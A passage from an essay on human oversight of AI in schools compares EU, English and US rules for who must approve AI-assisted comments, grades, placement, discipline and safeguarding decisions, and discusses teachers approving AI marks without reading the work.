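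The table compares the main rules. "Required" means a law or binding rule calls for a person, and "advised" means only guidance does.

| Decision | EU | England | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on a draft | No approval of each comment required. Oversight required from December 2027 if the tool is high-risk. | Advised | Advised |
| Class grade | Oversight required from December 2027, but not approval of each grade | Advised. Required if the work counts towards a regulated qualification. | Depends on the state. In California, the teacher determines the grade. |
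| Public examination grade | Required now for significant decisions, with exceptions. Further oversight required from December 2027. | Required. AI can't be the sole marker. | Depends on the state. Texas lets most of its engine's scores stand. |
| Placement | Same as for examination grades | Required if a student contests a significant automated decision | Required for children with disabilities |
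| Discipline | National law governs most decisions. Oversight of AI that monitors tests required from December 2027. | Required. Only the head teacher can suspend or exclude a student from a state school. | Required. Public schools must hear the student before most suspensions. |
| Safeguarding | Depends on national child protection law | Required. Each school must have a safeguarding lead, but sending AI alerts to the lead is only advised. | States require staff to report suspected abuse. Nevada also bars AI from counsellors' mental-health work. |

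Discipline is well protected from full automation, mostly by laws that weren't written with AI in mind. But the person deciding often relies on evidence from software. A head teacher who excludes a student because of a software report, without checking it, has followed the rule about who decides but doesn't have a good reason for the exclusion. For exams taken at home, Ofqual told exam boards in December 2023 that using AI as the only invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules. When a student may have used AI to write coursework, JCQ advises that staff who know the student and their usual standard are normally the best judges.

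### When a person signs without looking

Most of these rules specify who must decide, but it is much harder for a rule to make that person examine the work. Suppose the history teacher has 20 coursework essays of 4,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, each takes 16 minutes to read, and all 20 take more than five hours. If the software's log shows that the teacher confirmed all 20 marks in ten minutes, the teacher has broken JCQ's rule. But someone has to check the log to discover this, and the log would show much more plausible times if the teacher had left each essay open on the screen without reading it.

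The five hours also show why strict review limits the time saved. AI can help the teacher decide on a mark or write the comment, but the teacher still has to read the work. Williamson accepts that human review is hard to add without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive. The Belgian maths graders saved some time even though they checked every answer, but the saving would probably be smaller for long essays, where reading takes most of the time.

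Requiring teachers to read the work in full doesn't remove the influence of the AI's suggestion either. JCQ tells the teacher to decide the mark regardless of the AI's result, but it doesn't tell the teacher to decide before seeing that result. A school could add that safeguard itself, and it would take little extra time because the teacher has to read the work anyway.

When the stakes are low, requiring teachers to read all AI output in full could do more harm than good. Teachers might approve practice comments unread, or they might stop using AI for them, and students would go back to waiting weeks for feedback. The EU's approach, which requires a capable overseer but not a signature on each comment, suits this work better. It suits final grades less well, because the power to correct a wrong grade does little for the student if nobody uses it.

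Responsibility can also fall on the person with the least control. JCQ holds the teacher responsible for the mark, while the school usually chooses the software and sets the timetable. Article 26 partly corrects this by requiring the school to give its overseers support as well as authority. A school that bought a grader to save marking time and then allowed no time for checking would struggle to show that it had provided that support.
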